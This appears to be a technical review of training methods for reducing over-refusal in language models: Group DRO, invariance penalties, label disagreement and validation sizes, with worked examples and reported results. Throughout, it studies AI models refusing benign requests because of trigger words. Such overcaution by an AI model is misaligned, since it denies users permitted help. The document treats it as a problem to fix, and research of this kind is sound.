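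Exactly equal performance across groups isn't worth pursuing for its own sake. Benign requests that mention something untraceable are probably harder to recognize than benign requests in general, and a developer could close the gap by making the model worse at the easier requests. Group DRO doesn't reward this, because it minimizes the highest group loss and has no term for differences between groups.

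### Disagreement about intent

Labelling the groups assumes that annotators can say which prompts are benign, but for many prompts they can't do so consistently. Three annotators labelled each item of the test set in *WildGuard* (2024). Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.72 on whether the model's response was a refusal.

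In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The ratings diverged most for prompts written to be moderately to fairly harmful, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. They selected borderline prompts, so the study shows where people disagree but not how often they would disagree on ordinary data.

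Using language models instead of people to label queries still leaves disagreement about the labels. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* by Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), six models classified 300 queries about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 13.8% of them dual-use, while Gemma 3 labeled 58.8%. The share labeled safe ranged from 12.7% to 80.9%, so a developer who used these models to assign groups could get a benign group about six times larger with one model than with another. For queries about violence and similar harms, no model labeled more than about 7% safe.

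Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of annotator disagreement: misunderstanding of the task, an unclear policy, and different values. Clearer instructions fix only the misunderstandings, which matter particularly for refusal data. In one dataset, some annotators marked a conversation unsafe because the user had asked for something harmful, although the task was to judge the model's reply. Many safety datasets give a single label to a prompt and its answer, and a developer who treats that label as a description of the prompt's intent will put prompts in the wrong groups.

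Labelling errors are especially harmful here because they can be concentrated in prompts containing the same words that mislead the model. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit comparing WildGuard's labels with verdicts under a different safety policy. Many of the disagreements involved borderline dual-use cases or benign prompts with sensitive terms, which stricter rules flag as harmful. A small error rate in a large group can also mislabel much of a small group. If annotators mistake 2% of the 4,500 harmful prompts with the trigger word for benign, the group of 100 benign prompts with the word gains 90 harmful ones, and nearly half of it is wrong. Group DRO would then put extra weight on teaching the model to comply with those harmful prompts.

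Some projects report high agreement. Human annotators accepted 97.8% of the dual-use labels that Uppaal and colleagues showed them, and all of the benign and malicious labels. But one model had written the prompts to fit their labels, and another had filtered out those that didn't fit. The annotators were also confirming proposed labels rather than choosing their own. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used real questions from a security forum. Three experts reviewed 300 candidates separately, discussed their disagreements and kept 150 that all three accepted, split equally among benign, ambiguous and high-risk requests. Both procedures give cleaner labels partly by excluding the prompts that are hardest to label, and over-refusal is likely to be common among those prompts.

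Labellers could ignore intent altogether. Linder and colleagues had experts disregard the user's stated purpose and rate what the request would technically accomplish. Three frontier models refused Linder and colleagues' cloud-storage request with one preamble and carried it out with another. Intent labels might put the two versions in different groups, but content labels put them in the same one. Content labels suit cybersecurity, where anyone can claim to be a defender, better than they suit requests whose purpose is plain. OpenAI's safe-completion training, described earlier, also avoids a yes-or-no decision about intent. Yuan and colleagues call intent "relatively subjective" and say that their own intent classifier labels some arguably dual-use prompts malicious. Measuring worst-group accuracy on refusals, however, requires a single correct decision for every prompt, and dual-use prompts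 may not have one.

### When the groups miss the spurious feature

*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) showed that Group DRO can lose nearly all of its advantage when the group labels are accurate but describe the wrong thing. None of the paper's three tasks involves refusals. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model classifies hair as blond or dark, and gender is the misleading attribute. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. The third task, sorting tweets into hateful, abusive, spam and normal, is the closest to a lexical confound because the writer's dialect correlates with the tweet's category.

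The CelebA experiment used two groups designed to conflict. One contained all 1,387 blond men, along with 48,749 dark-haired women and no blonde women. The other contained no blond men. Giving the first group more weight teaches the model that men can be blond, but also that women have dark hair. Group DRO can only raise or lower the weight of a whole group, so no setting removes both associations.

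The table gives worst-group accuracy, always measured on the correct groups.

| Task | ERM | Group DRO, aligned groups | Group DRO, misaligned groups | GC-DRO, misaligned groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

The misaligned groups for the first two tasks are deliberately adversarial. For the tweets, Zhou and colleagues used an ordinary shortcut, grouping by dialect and leaving out the label. A developer who listed trigger words but didn't judge intent would be taking the same shortcut, which improved on ERM by less than one point on the tweets.

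Zhou and colleagues' fix, group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), also gives more weight to the highest-loss examples within each group. It recovered much of the lost accuracy, but compared with misaligned Group DRO, average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 89.3% on CelebA and from 79.6% to 72.0% on the tweets. In refusal training, mislabelled prompts also tend to have a high loss, so GC-DRO could give extra weight to the disputed labels described above. Zhou and colleagues still used correct groups in the validation data to select every model.

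A later study, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025), found a related failure but did not test the repair. It kept the CelebA groups correct but changed the smallest one, blond men, so that none wore glasses in training and all did in the test. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data. Jo and colleagues reached 72.1% with a method that also guards against variation within each group. In refusal training, the small group might be benign prompts containing "kill" that are all about programming. A model could learn to answer those and still refuse the question about killing weeds.

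### How many labelled prompts a validation set needs

Even a developer who leaves the training data unlabelled needs some groups to choose between models, and a later section takes up evidence that labels matter more for that choice than for training. The minimum size follows from the standard error of a measured error rate. If the true rate in a group is $p$ and the validation set has $n$ prompts from that group, then

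$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad n = \frac{p(1-p)}{\text{SE}^2} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.02^2} = 225$$

for an error rate of 10% and a standard error of 2 percentage points. That is not very precise. About 95% of such measurements would fall between 6% and 14%, and halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

At 225 prompts per group, four groups need 900 prompts, which a small team can label. Sixty-four groups need 14,400, and it may be hard to find 225 for each. The second premise, that someone can label the relevant groups, is therefore reasonable for one or two attributes that a developer has already identified, but not for every combination of plausible attributes.

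Finding the prompts can take more work than labelling them. In the dataset of 10,000, one prompt in 100 is benign and contains the trigger word, so a random sample would have to include about 22,500 prompts to yield 225 of these. If annotators searched for the word first, they would still have to read about 10,350 prompts, because only one in 46 prompts with the word is benign. Real user traffic probably contains many more harmless uses of the word, which would reduce the work. Writing the prompts would take even less work, though they may not resemble what users ask.

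Existing test sets are small by this measure. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, enough for one group. Uppaal and colleagues have 115 prompts for each main version, and Yang and colleagues have 50 in each category. At a 10% error rate, 115 prompts give a standard error of 2.8 points and 50 give 4.2 points. Delzer and Bender compared correction methods on images and found that the choice of model and settings was unreliable when the validation data had too few minority examples. Zhou and colleagues merged test groups of fewer than 100 tweets. Merging makes the estimate less noisy but can hide a high error rate in one of the groups.

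Picking out the group with the highest measured error rate also biases the estimate upward. If a model's true error rate is 10% in all 64 groups and each has 225 validation prompts, the worst measured rate will typically be about 15% by chance. With four groups, it will be about 12%. Larger samples shrink this bias but don't fix labeling errors. If annotators mislabel 10% of a group's prompts, a flawless model will appear to fail on 10% of them, however many prompts they add.

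## Optimizing the worst group

Once every training prompt has an intent label and an attribute value, Group DRO can minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss over all prompts. Most later work builds on the version that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) presented in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They tested it on photographs and sentence pairs, not on refusals.

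### The objective and one update

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on the training examples in group $g$, with $m$ groups in all. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The right-hand side is easier to optimize, since the weights can shift gradually and don't have to jump from group to group. Starting from equal weights, each training step goes as follows:

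1. Draw a batch in which every group is equally likely to appear, however small its share of the data.
2. Compute the average loss $L_g$ of each group in the batch.
3. Multiply each weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and divide by the total so that the weights again sum to one.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

The table shows one update on the four groups of the invented dataset, with a step size of 0.5. The losses are for a model that has begun to rely on the word.

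| Group | Share of data | Old weight | Loss | Old weight × $e^{0.5 \times \text{loss}}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the word | 45% | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.263 | 0.11 |
| Harmful, without the word | 5% | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.680 | 0.29 |
| Benign, with the word | 1% | 0.25 | 3.0 | 1.120 | 0.48 |
| Benign, without the word | 49% | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.263 | 0.11 |

Under ERM, the 100 benign prompts with the word make up 1% of the objective. After this one update they make up 48%, so each of them counts about 48 times as much as it would in ordinary training. If the losses stayed the same, the group's weight would reach 0.68 after a second update and 0.99 after ten, because a group's weight depends on its accumulated loss:

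$$q_g^{(T)} \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_g^{(t)}\Big)$$

In practice, the loss on those 100 prompts falls as the model learns to answer them, until other groups' losses are just as high. The weights stop changing when every group that still has weight has the same loss.

Xue and colleagues use a fixed number, α, to weight harmful against benign prompts. Group DRO instead adjusts its weights during training and can give different weights to prompts with and without the word.

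In the invented dataset, the ideal weights are equal if the model can identify intent equally well in all four groups. With each group at 0.25, the weight on prompts containing the word is split evenly between harmful and benign ones. The word then carries no information about harm, and the model gets the lowest loss by following intent alone. Group DRO therefore arrives at the same weights that plain balancing sets from the start. It is more useful when one group is harder than the rest. If benign questions about killing things are harder to recognize than benign questions about cooking, Group DRO will keep more than a quarter of the weight on them.

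The algorithm adds less than 5% to training time. For convex losses, which have no local minima worse than the global minimum, Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on the gap to the best possible worst-group loss. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps and grows in proportion to the number of groups, so going from four groups to 64 multiplies the number of steps needed to guarantee a given gap by at least 256. This is a worst-case bound, and neural networks don't have convex losses, but it is another reason to be wary of crossing many attributes.

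### The 2019 experiments

Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA and MultiNLI, both described above, and Waterbirds, a dataset they made. Waterbirds contains 4,795 photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 photographs show a waterbird on land. They fine-tuned standard networks of the time, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text.

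At first Group DRO barely helped. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, with ERM before each arrow and Group DRO after it.

| Task | Standard training | Strong weight penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% → 76.9% | 21.3% → 84.6% | 6.7% → 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% → 41.1% | 37.8% → 86.7% | 25.0% → 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% → 66.4% | No benefit | 66.0% → 77.7% |

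Under standard training, ERM and Group DRO both got at least 99% of the training examples right, even in the worst group. A network that fits every example has almost no loss in any group, so the highest group loss and the average loss are both near zero, which leaves Group DRO almost no loss to reweight. Group DRO did about as well as ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI, but 17 points better on Waterbirds.

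The results changed when the researchers kept the networks from fitting every training example. They either penalized large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual or stopped training early, after one pass over the images or three over the text. Networks trained with ERM then fit the small groups poorly, so their worst-group accuracy mostly fell, while those trained with Group DRO still fit these groups well. Group DRO's average accuracy was only slightly lower than ERM's. With early stopping, it was 91.8% compared with 94.6% on CelebA, and 81.4% compared with 82.8% on MultiNLI.

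The table overstates Group DRO's advantage because some of these settings are very bad for ERM. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping points for each method and picked the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. ERM then reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, while Group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. Sampling equally from each group, with no adaptive weights, achieved most of Group DRO's gain over ERM on the two image datasets (88.0% and 83.3%) but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI (64.8%). The Waterbirds validation set had far more of the rare combinations than the training set, and Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning to be noisier without those extra examples.

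Refusal training usually stops after a few passes over the data, so it already has some early stopping built in. But stock refusals are very easy to fit, so a model could reach almost zero loss on them while its loss on helpful answers is still far from zero.

Small groups also tend to do worse on new examples than on training examples. In one Waterbirds run, the smallest group's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, this would add 0.20 to the loss for the 100 benign prompts with the trigger word and 0.03 to the loss for the 4,900 without it. The small group must therefore reach a lower training loss before the algorithm treats the two as equal.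 The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

Another result is encouraging for developers with imperfect word lists. The researchers replaced the gender label in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct label and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is a good proxy for gender in celebrity photographs, whereas the misaligned groups that Zhou and colleagues chose hid the problem and removed nearly all of the benefit. A list containing "kill" and "murder" may therefore also help with "slay", which tends to appear in similar prompts.

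### Why refusals and answers have different losses

In those experiments, every example had one label and one loss, so losses were roughly comparable across groups. Refusal training is harder to fit into this scheme because the model has to produce text. Refusals are short and similar, whereas helpful answers are long and varied, so even a very good model can't predict their exact wording.

Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens and a helpful answer has 300. A model that makes the right decision has a loss of 0.05 per token on the refusal and 0.80 per token on the answer. A model that follows the word rule makes the wrong decision in two groups, which adds 6 to the loss on the first token. It predicts the remaining tokens normally, because training always conditions it on the correct preceding tokens. The table compares four ways of measuring each group's loss, using these invented figures. "Excess"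 means the loss minus that of a reference model that makes the right decision.

| Group | Total loss | Loss per token | Excess per token | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the word | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, without the word | 7 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Benign, with the word | 246 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 6 |
| Benign, without the word | 240 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

With losses summed over tokens, Group DRO would put nearly all the weight on the two benign groups and never correct the missed refusals. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of response length but not of response variety, so a correctly answered benign prompt still has more than twice the loss of a harmful prompt that the model wrongly answers.

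Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, ran into this problem when they trained language models on a mixture of restaurant reviews and news. Their remedy was to subtract from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest loss that any model could achieve on that topic:

$$\ell(x, z; \theta) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

Here $x$ is a sentence, $z$ is its topic and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability. A very simple model, fitted to each topic separately, estimates the first term by predicting each word from the one before it. Without the subtraction, training concentrated almost entirely on news, because news is harder to predict than reviews. When reviews made up a tenth of the data, training with the subtraction gave a perplexity on reviews (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 5.5 points lower than ordinary training did.

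Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used a similar idea to choose the mixture of sources for pretraining. They first trained a small reference model in the ordinary way, and then trained a second model of the same size with Group DRO on the excess loss:

$$\lambda_g = \frac{1}{\sum_{x \in B_g} |x|} \sum_{x \in B_g} \sum_{j=1}^{|x|} \max\{\ell_{\theta,j}(x) - \ell_{\text{ref},j}(x),\, 0\}$$

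$B_g$ is the part of the batch that comes from source $g$, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in $x$, and $\ell_{\theta,j}$ and $\ell_{\text{ref},j}$ are the two models' losses on token $j$. Raw loss alone did not work as well. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture scored 6.5 points higher on average on question-answering and similar tasks than one trained on the default mixture.

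For refusals, excess loss per token has a flaw that these two studies had no reason to consider. It detects both errors in the table, but it is 15 times higher for missed refusals than for over-refusals because the same total excess of 6 is divided by 20 tokens in the first case and 300 in the second. A developer who wanted less over-refusal would get an objective that gives it almost no weight. Total excess is the same for both errors, at least in this idealized case. In real training, the $\max$ in the formula keeps every chance difference that makes the model look worse and drops those that make it look better, and the ones it keeps add up over a long answer.

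It may be better to measure the loss only where the model starts to refuse or answer. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, compute such a score, though they use it in a consistency penalty and not in Group DRO. Their model first restates the request, and the score measures how strongly the model then favors words that open a refusal over words that open an answer at the next token. The length of the rest of the response doesn't affect the score, but the score relies on a list of opening words and would miss a refusal that begins with "Sure".

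The choice of reference model matters just as much. If the developer trains the reference with ERM on the same refusal data, as Xie and colleagues did with their pretraining data, it will probably learn the word rule too. Its loss on benign prompts that contain the word will then be high, the excess loss will be close to zero, and Group DRO will give little weight to the group it should help. Fitting a separate reference to each group, as Oren and colleagues did with topics, avoids this because a model trained only on benign prompts with helpful answers has no word rule to learn.

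*DoReMi* also found that Group DRO worked less well on a larger model. At 280 million parameters, the model trained with Group DRO beat an ordinarily trained one on 19 of 22 sources, but at 1 billion parameters it did worse on all 22. The researchers then resampled the data using the source weights from the 1-billion-parameter run and trained a new model of that size in the ordinary way, which beat the ordinarily trained baseline on 19 sources. They suspect that multiplying the loss by a weight works less well than drawing the examples more often. A developer could likewise use Group DRO on a small model to find weights for the refusal data, then train the large model normally on data balanced according to those weights.

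### Worst-group training on preferences

Preference data avoid part of the problem, because DPO gives each pair of answers a single loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group objective to it:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D_g}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h_\pi)\big], \qquad h_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

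In this formula, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $D_g$ is the data from group $g$. The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of it from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss responds. The algorithm updates the group weights almost as in the table of one update, but corrects for group size. Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization.

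At the start of training, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so every pair in every group has a loss of $\log 2$. Pairs for refusal training also usually contain one refusal and one helpful answer, whatever the prompt's intent, so their lengths are roughly comparable across groups. Preference training therefore looks like a more natural place than SFT to try Group DRO on refusals.

However, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on opinion surveys answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with each country as a group. Over five runs, the group-robust version of a method closely related to DPO did better than the standard version on the worst-performing country, with lower loss and higher accuracy. In simulations, it also did better than weighting each group by the inverse of its size, particularly when the groups differed in difficulty as well as size. They mention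 helpful and harmful data as a possible use but didn't test it. They also say the method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to each prompt, which makes sense when the groups are countries but would have to change for refusals. In refusal training, the group includes the intent label, so adding the name would give the model the right answer, and real users' requests don't come with that label.

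### How wrong labels capture the weight

Group DRO directs training towards whatever has a high loss, and wrong labels reliably produce high losses. In the previous section's example, annotators mislabel 2% of the 4,500 harmful prompts containing the trigger word as benign, which puts 90 harmful prompts into a group with 100 benign ones. Suppose a model recognizes intent perfectly but can't tell which harmful prompts are mislabeled. Let $r$ be the probability that it refuses a harmful prompt containing the word.

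ERM would set $r$ to 98%, because 4,410 of the 4,500 have a refusal as their target. Group DRO looks at two group losses. The harmful group's loss is $-\log r$, which falls as the model refuses more. The supposedly benign group's loss is $-\tfrac{90}{190}\log(1-r)$ even if the model answers all 100 truly benign prompts, and this rises as the model refuses more. The higher of the two is lowest where they meet:

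$$-\log r = -\tfrac{90}{190}\log(1-r) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.63$$

The optimal solution under Group DRO therefore gives a harmful request containing the word only a 63% chance of refusal. This follows from the objective when 2% of one group's labels are wrong, not from a failure in the optimization. A large network could avoid the compromise by memorizing the 90 prompts, but the regularization that Group DRO needs to work also makes memorizing harder.

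Ambiguous prompts have a similar effect. If annotators split evenly on a type of dual-use request, about half of these requests fall into a harmful group and half into a benign one. The model can't have a low loss on both halves, so the group with the highest proportion of such requests may keep a high loss, and therefore a high weight, until training ends.

Averaging over larger groups gives some protection against noisy examples. When Oren and colleagues removed the topics and let the algorithm pick any fifth of the sentences as the worst case, it tended to pick garbled ones. Perplexity rose above 80, whereas a model trained only on reviews reached 32. Xie and colleagues warn that with very fine-grained groups, the method can put all the weight on a few worst-case examples. The same concern applies to methods without groups. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via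 Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, train against the worst distribution within a set distance of the preference data. That distribution can shift weight towards individual pairs with high losses, and there is no group average to dilute a wrong label.

Subtracting a reference loss doesn't solve this, because the loss alone can't distinguish a mislabelled prompt from one the model hasn't learned. A reference model trained on all the data would also refuse the 90 mislabelled prompts, so their excess loss would be small. But it would probably refuse the 100 benign prompts too, making their excess loss just as small. A reference model fitted only to this group would answer all 190, so both kinds would have a large excess loss.

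Limiting how far the weights can move is a more practical safeguard. Xie and colleagues mix a small uniform component into the weights at every step, but at 0.1% it mainly keeps group weights from falling to zero. *Robust Learning of A Group DRO Neuron*, by Cao, Li and colleagues, allows a penalty on weights that differ from uniform. Its algorithm achieves a worst-group loss within a constant factor of the best possible, even with arbitrarily wrong labels, though the proof covers only a single artificial neuron. For refusals, the obvious step is to have people reread the highest-loss prompts in any small group that is gaining weight. In the example, that means rereading 190 prompts, which would take an afternoon.

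### A use in safety training

At least one team has used Group DRO to train a language model to be safe, though for a different problem. Companies such as OpenAI have let customers fine-tune their models, which can undo refusal training even if the customer's data are harmless. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to make the original training more durable.

Their data were 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers. To form groups, they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples. Any prompt that the model answered safely before this run but harmfully at some point during it went into the "vulnerable" group, and the rest went into the "invulnerable" group. They then safety-trained a pretrained model, choosing at each step which group to draw from, with a probability that rose with the group's loss.

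They also added weight perturbations. At each step they shifted the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most increased the group's loss, and trained the model to do well there too:

$$f_g(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_g(\theta) + \lambda\, L_g(\theta + \epsilon_g)$$

The shift is $\epsilon_g$, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over training, so by the end the model trains only on the perturbed loss. The idea is that later fine-tuning also shifts the parameters, and a model trained with small shifts should forget less.

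To test this, they fine-tuned each model on film-review classification with 10% harmful examples, then measured how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new malicious instructions.

| Safety training | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 32.9% |
| Full method | 20.0% |
| Full method, 10% of group labels swapped | 21.1% |
| Full method without groups | 26.4% |
| Sampling by inverse group size | 28.6% |
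| Vulnerable group only | 29.3% |
| Invulnerable group only | 34.0% |

The full method also did better after fine-tuning on three other tasks. Across all four tasks, harmful answers averaged 24.8%, compared with 34.5% for SFT. Chen and colleagues also reused groups found with a Llama model to train Qwen2.5-7B, and harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 33.1% to 22.1%.

The worst-group objective's contribution to this improvement is harder to determine. If the version without groups kept the perturbations, as its description suggests, they account for about half of the improvement, from 32.9% to 26.4%, and grouping with adaptive sampling accounts for the other half. The closest comparison is sampling by inverse group size, which seems to use the same groups and perturbations and change only how the weights are set. It did worse than not grouping, which suggests that the adaptive weights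 matter. No version used Group DRO without the perturbations, so the experiment didn't test whether the objective would help on its own.

Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs either. With 1,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points from sampling alone. The gap between 20.0% and 26.4% is much larger than that, but the gap between 20.0% and 21.1% is smaller, so swapping 10% of the labels may have made no difference. Those swaps are also milder than the errors in the example above, because they only moved safe answers between groups and did not teach the model to comply with anything.

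The study measured forgetting but did not measure over-refusal. Its safety data could not have taught the model to avoid over-refusal, because they contained only harmful prompts and a model could have done well at that stage by refusing everything. The models still classified film reviews about as well as before, but film reviews are unlikely to trigger refusals.

### No test on over-refusal yet

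As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of Group DRO on over-refusal. Recent work on robust preference training has other goals. *TPO* (2026), for example, aims to train models that serve diverse groups of users equally well. Research on over-refusal has mostly used other methods. *FalseReject* (2025) uses extra data for ordinary SFT, while Lu and colleagues use contrastive learning, which trains the model to represent harmful prompts and their benign look-alikes differently.

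Wu and colleagues come closest to testing a worst-group objective on over-refusal. They cite Group DRO as related work and also train on labelled groups, but each of their groups consists of one request in several formats, such as role-play or translation. Their objective trains the model to make consistent decisions within a group and doesn't give extra weight to the group with the highest loss. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset from 25.7% to 17.4%. This suggests that labelled groups are useful for reducing over-refusal, but it doesn't test the worst-group objective.

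A direct trial would not be very expensive. It would compare Group DRO, equal sampling from each group, and tuned ERM by training the same model on the same labelled prompts with each method, then measuring over-refusal and missed refusal on prompts with and without the trigger word. With 225 test prompts per group and error rates around 10%, the trial could detect differences of about six points between two methods. Several runs per method would be better, since fine-tuning the same model twice can give different refusal rates.

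## Penalizing behaviour that changes with context

Invariance penalties use environment labels, so a developer doesn't have to name the trigger word, which Group DRO requires. The penalties grow when a model's rule fits some environments better than others, so they should penalize rules based on wording but not rules based on intent.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, split a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns a prompt into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a decision. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, invariant risk minimization (IRM) is

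$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires a single classifier $w$ to be the best possible in every environment. No $w$ meets it if the features include the trigger word, because the best classifier relies on that word heavily in environments where it predicts harm well and lightly where it doesn't. If the features capture only intent, and intent predicts the label equally well everywhere, the same classifier is best in all environments.

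Each constraint is an optimization problem in its own right, which makes the exact version impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the decision score directly, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures how the loss in an environment would change if every score were scaled up or down slightly. If it isn't zero, the model is overconfident or underconfident in that environment. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

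Suppose the presence or absence of a trigger word matches the intent label for 90% of prompts in one environment and 80% in another, while the model's reading of intent is right 75% of the time in both. A model that follows the word has the lowest loss on the pooled data when it gives its prediction a probability of 85%. That is too cautious for the first environment and too confident for the second, so the gradients are −0.087 and +0.087, and their squares sum to 0.015. A model that follows its reading of intent, with a probability of 75%, has a gradient of zero in both environments. But its ordinary loss, summed over the two environments, is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the model that follows the word. The objective is therefore lower for the intent model only when $\lambda$ is about 20 or more, and a model that uses both signals could still beat the intent model at larger values of $\lambda$.

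### Variance risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty, V-REx, which compares the losses themselves:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\{R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\}$$

In the example above, the model that follows the word has a loss of 0.34 in one environment and 0.51 in the other. The model that follows intent has a loss of 0.56 in both, so the variance of its loss is zero. V-REx allows a higher loss in the environment where the word works well. Krueger and colleagues intend this, because the low loss there came from the shortcut.

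They tested both penalties on coloured handwritten digits with the same proportions as the example. Colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in all three.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% |
| Group DRO, with environments as groups | 22.3% |
| IRMv1 | 66.9% |
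| V-REx | 68.7% |
| ERM on digits without colour | 73.0% |

Group DRO does badly here because its groups are whole environments, and colour correctly predicts the label at least 80% of the time in both. The penalties also have an advantage in this table, since Krueger and colleagues used settings that earlier researchers had tuned on the test data.

V-REx needs the environments to be equally difficult for a model that follows intent. IRMv1 does not need this, because it compares the model's performance in each environment only with the best that the same features could achieve there. When some environments were inherently noisier than others, V-REx performed poorly and IRM succeeded, but V-REx did better when the environments contained different mixtures of digits or classes.

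In refusal data, noise would probably differ between environments, because disputed dual-use requests and, in SFT, long helpful answers keep a high loss whatever rule the model follows. V-REx would penalize the resulting gap in loss as if a shortcut had caused it, and could reduce the gap by fitting stock refusals worse.

### How much the environments have to differ

Neither penalty can detect a word that predicts harm equally well in every environment, because a model that relies on it is equally accurate and correctly confident in all of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, for a linear model, no amount of data can then identify the features to keep. When the strength of the correlation does vary, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures the difference between environments,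 so halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

Their experiments on images are less favourable to the penalty than the theory suggests. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Task | ERM, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

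More diverse environments helped ERM about as much as IRM on the digits, and more than IRM on the photographs. In the two photograph datasets, the researchers created "high diversity" by reducing the spurious correlation, so ERM had less of a shortcut to learn. A developer who can collect such data may not need the penalty.

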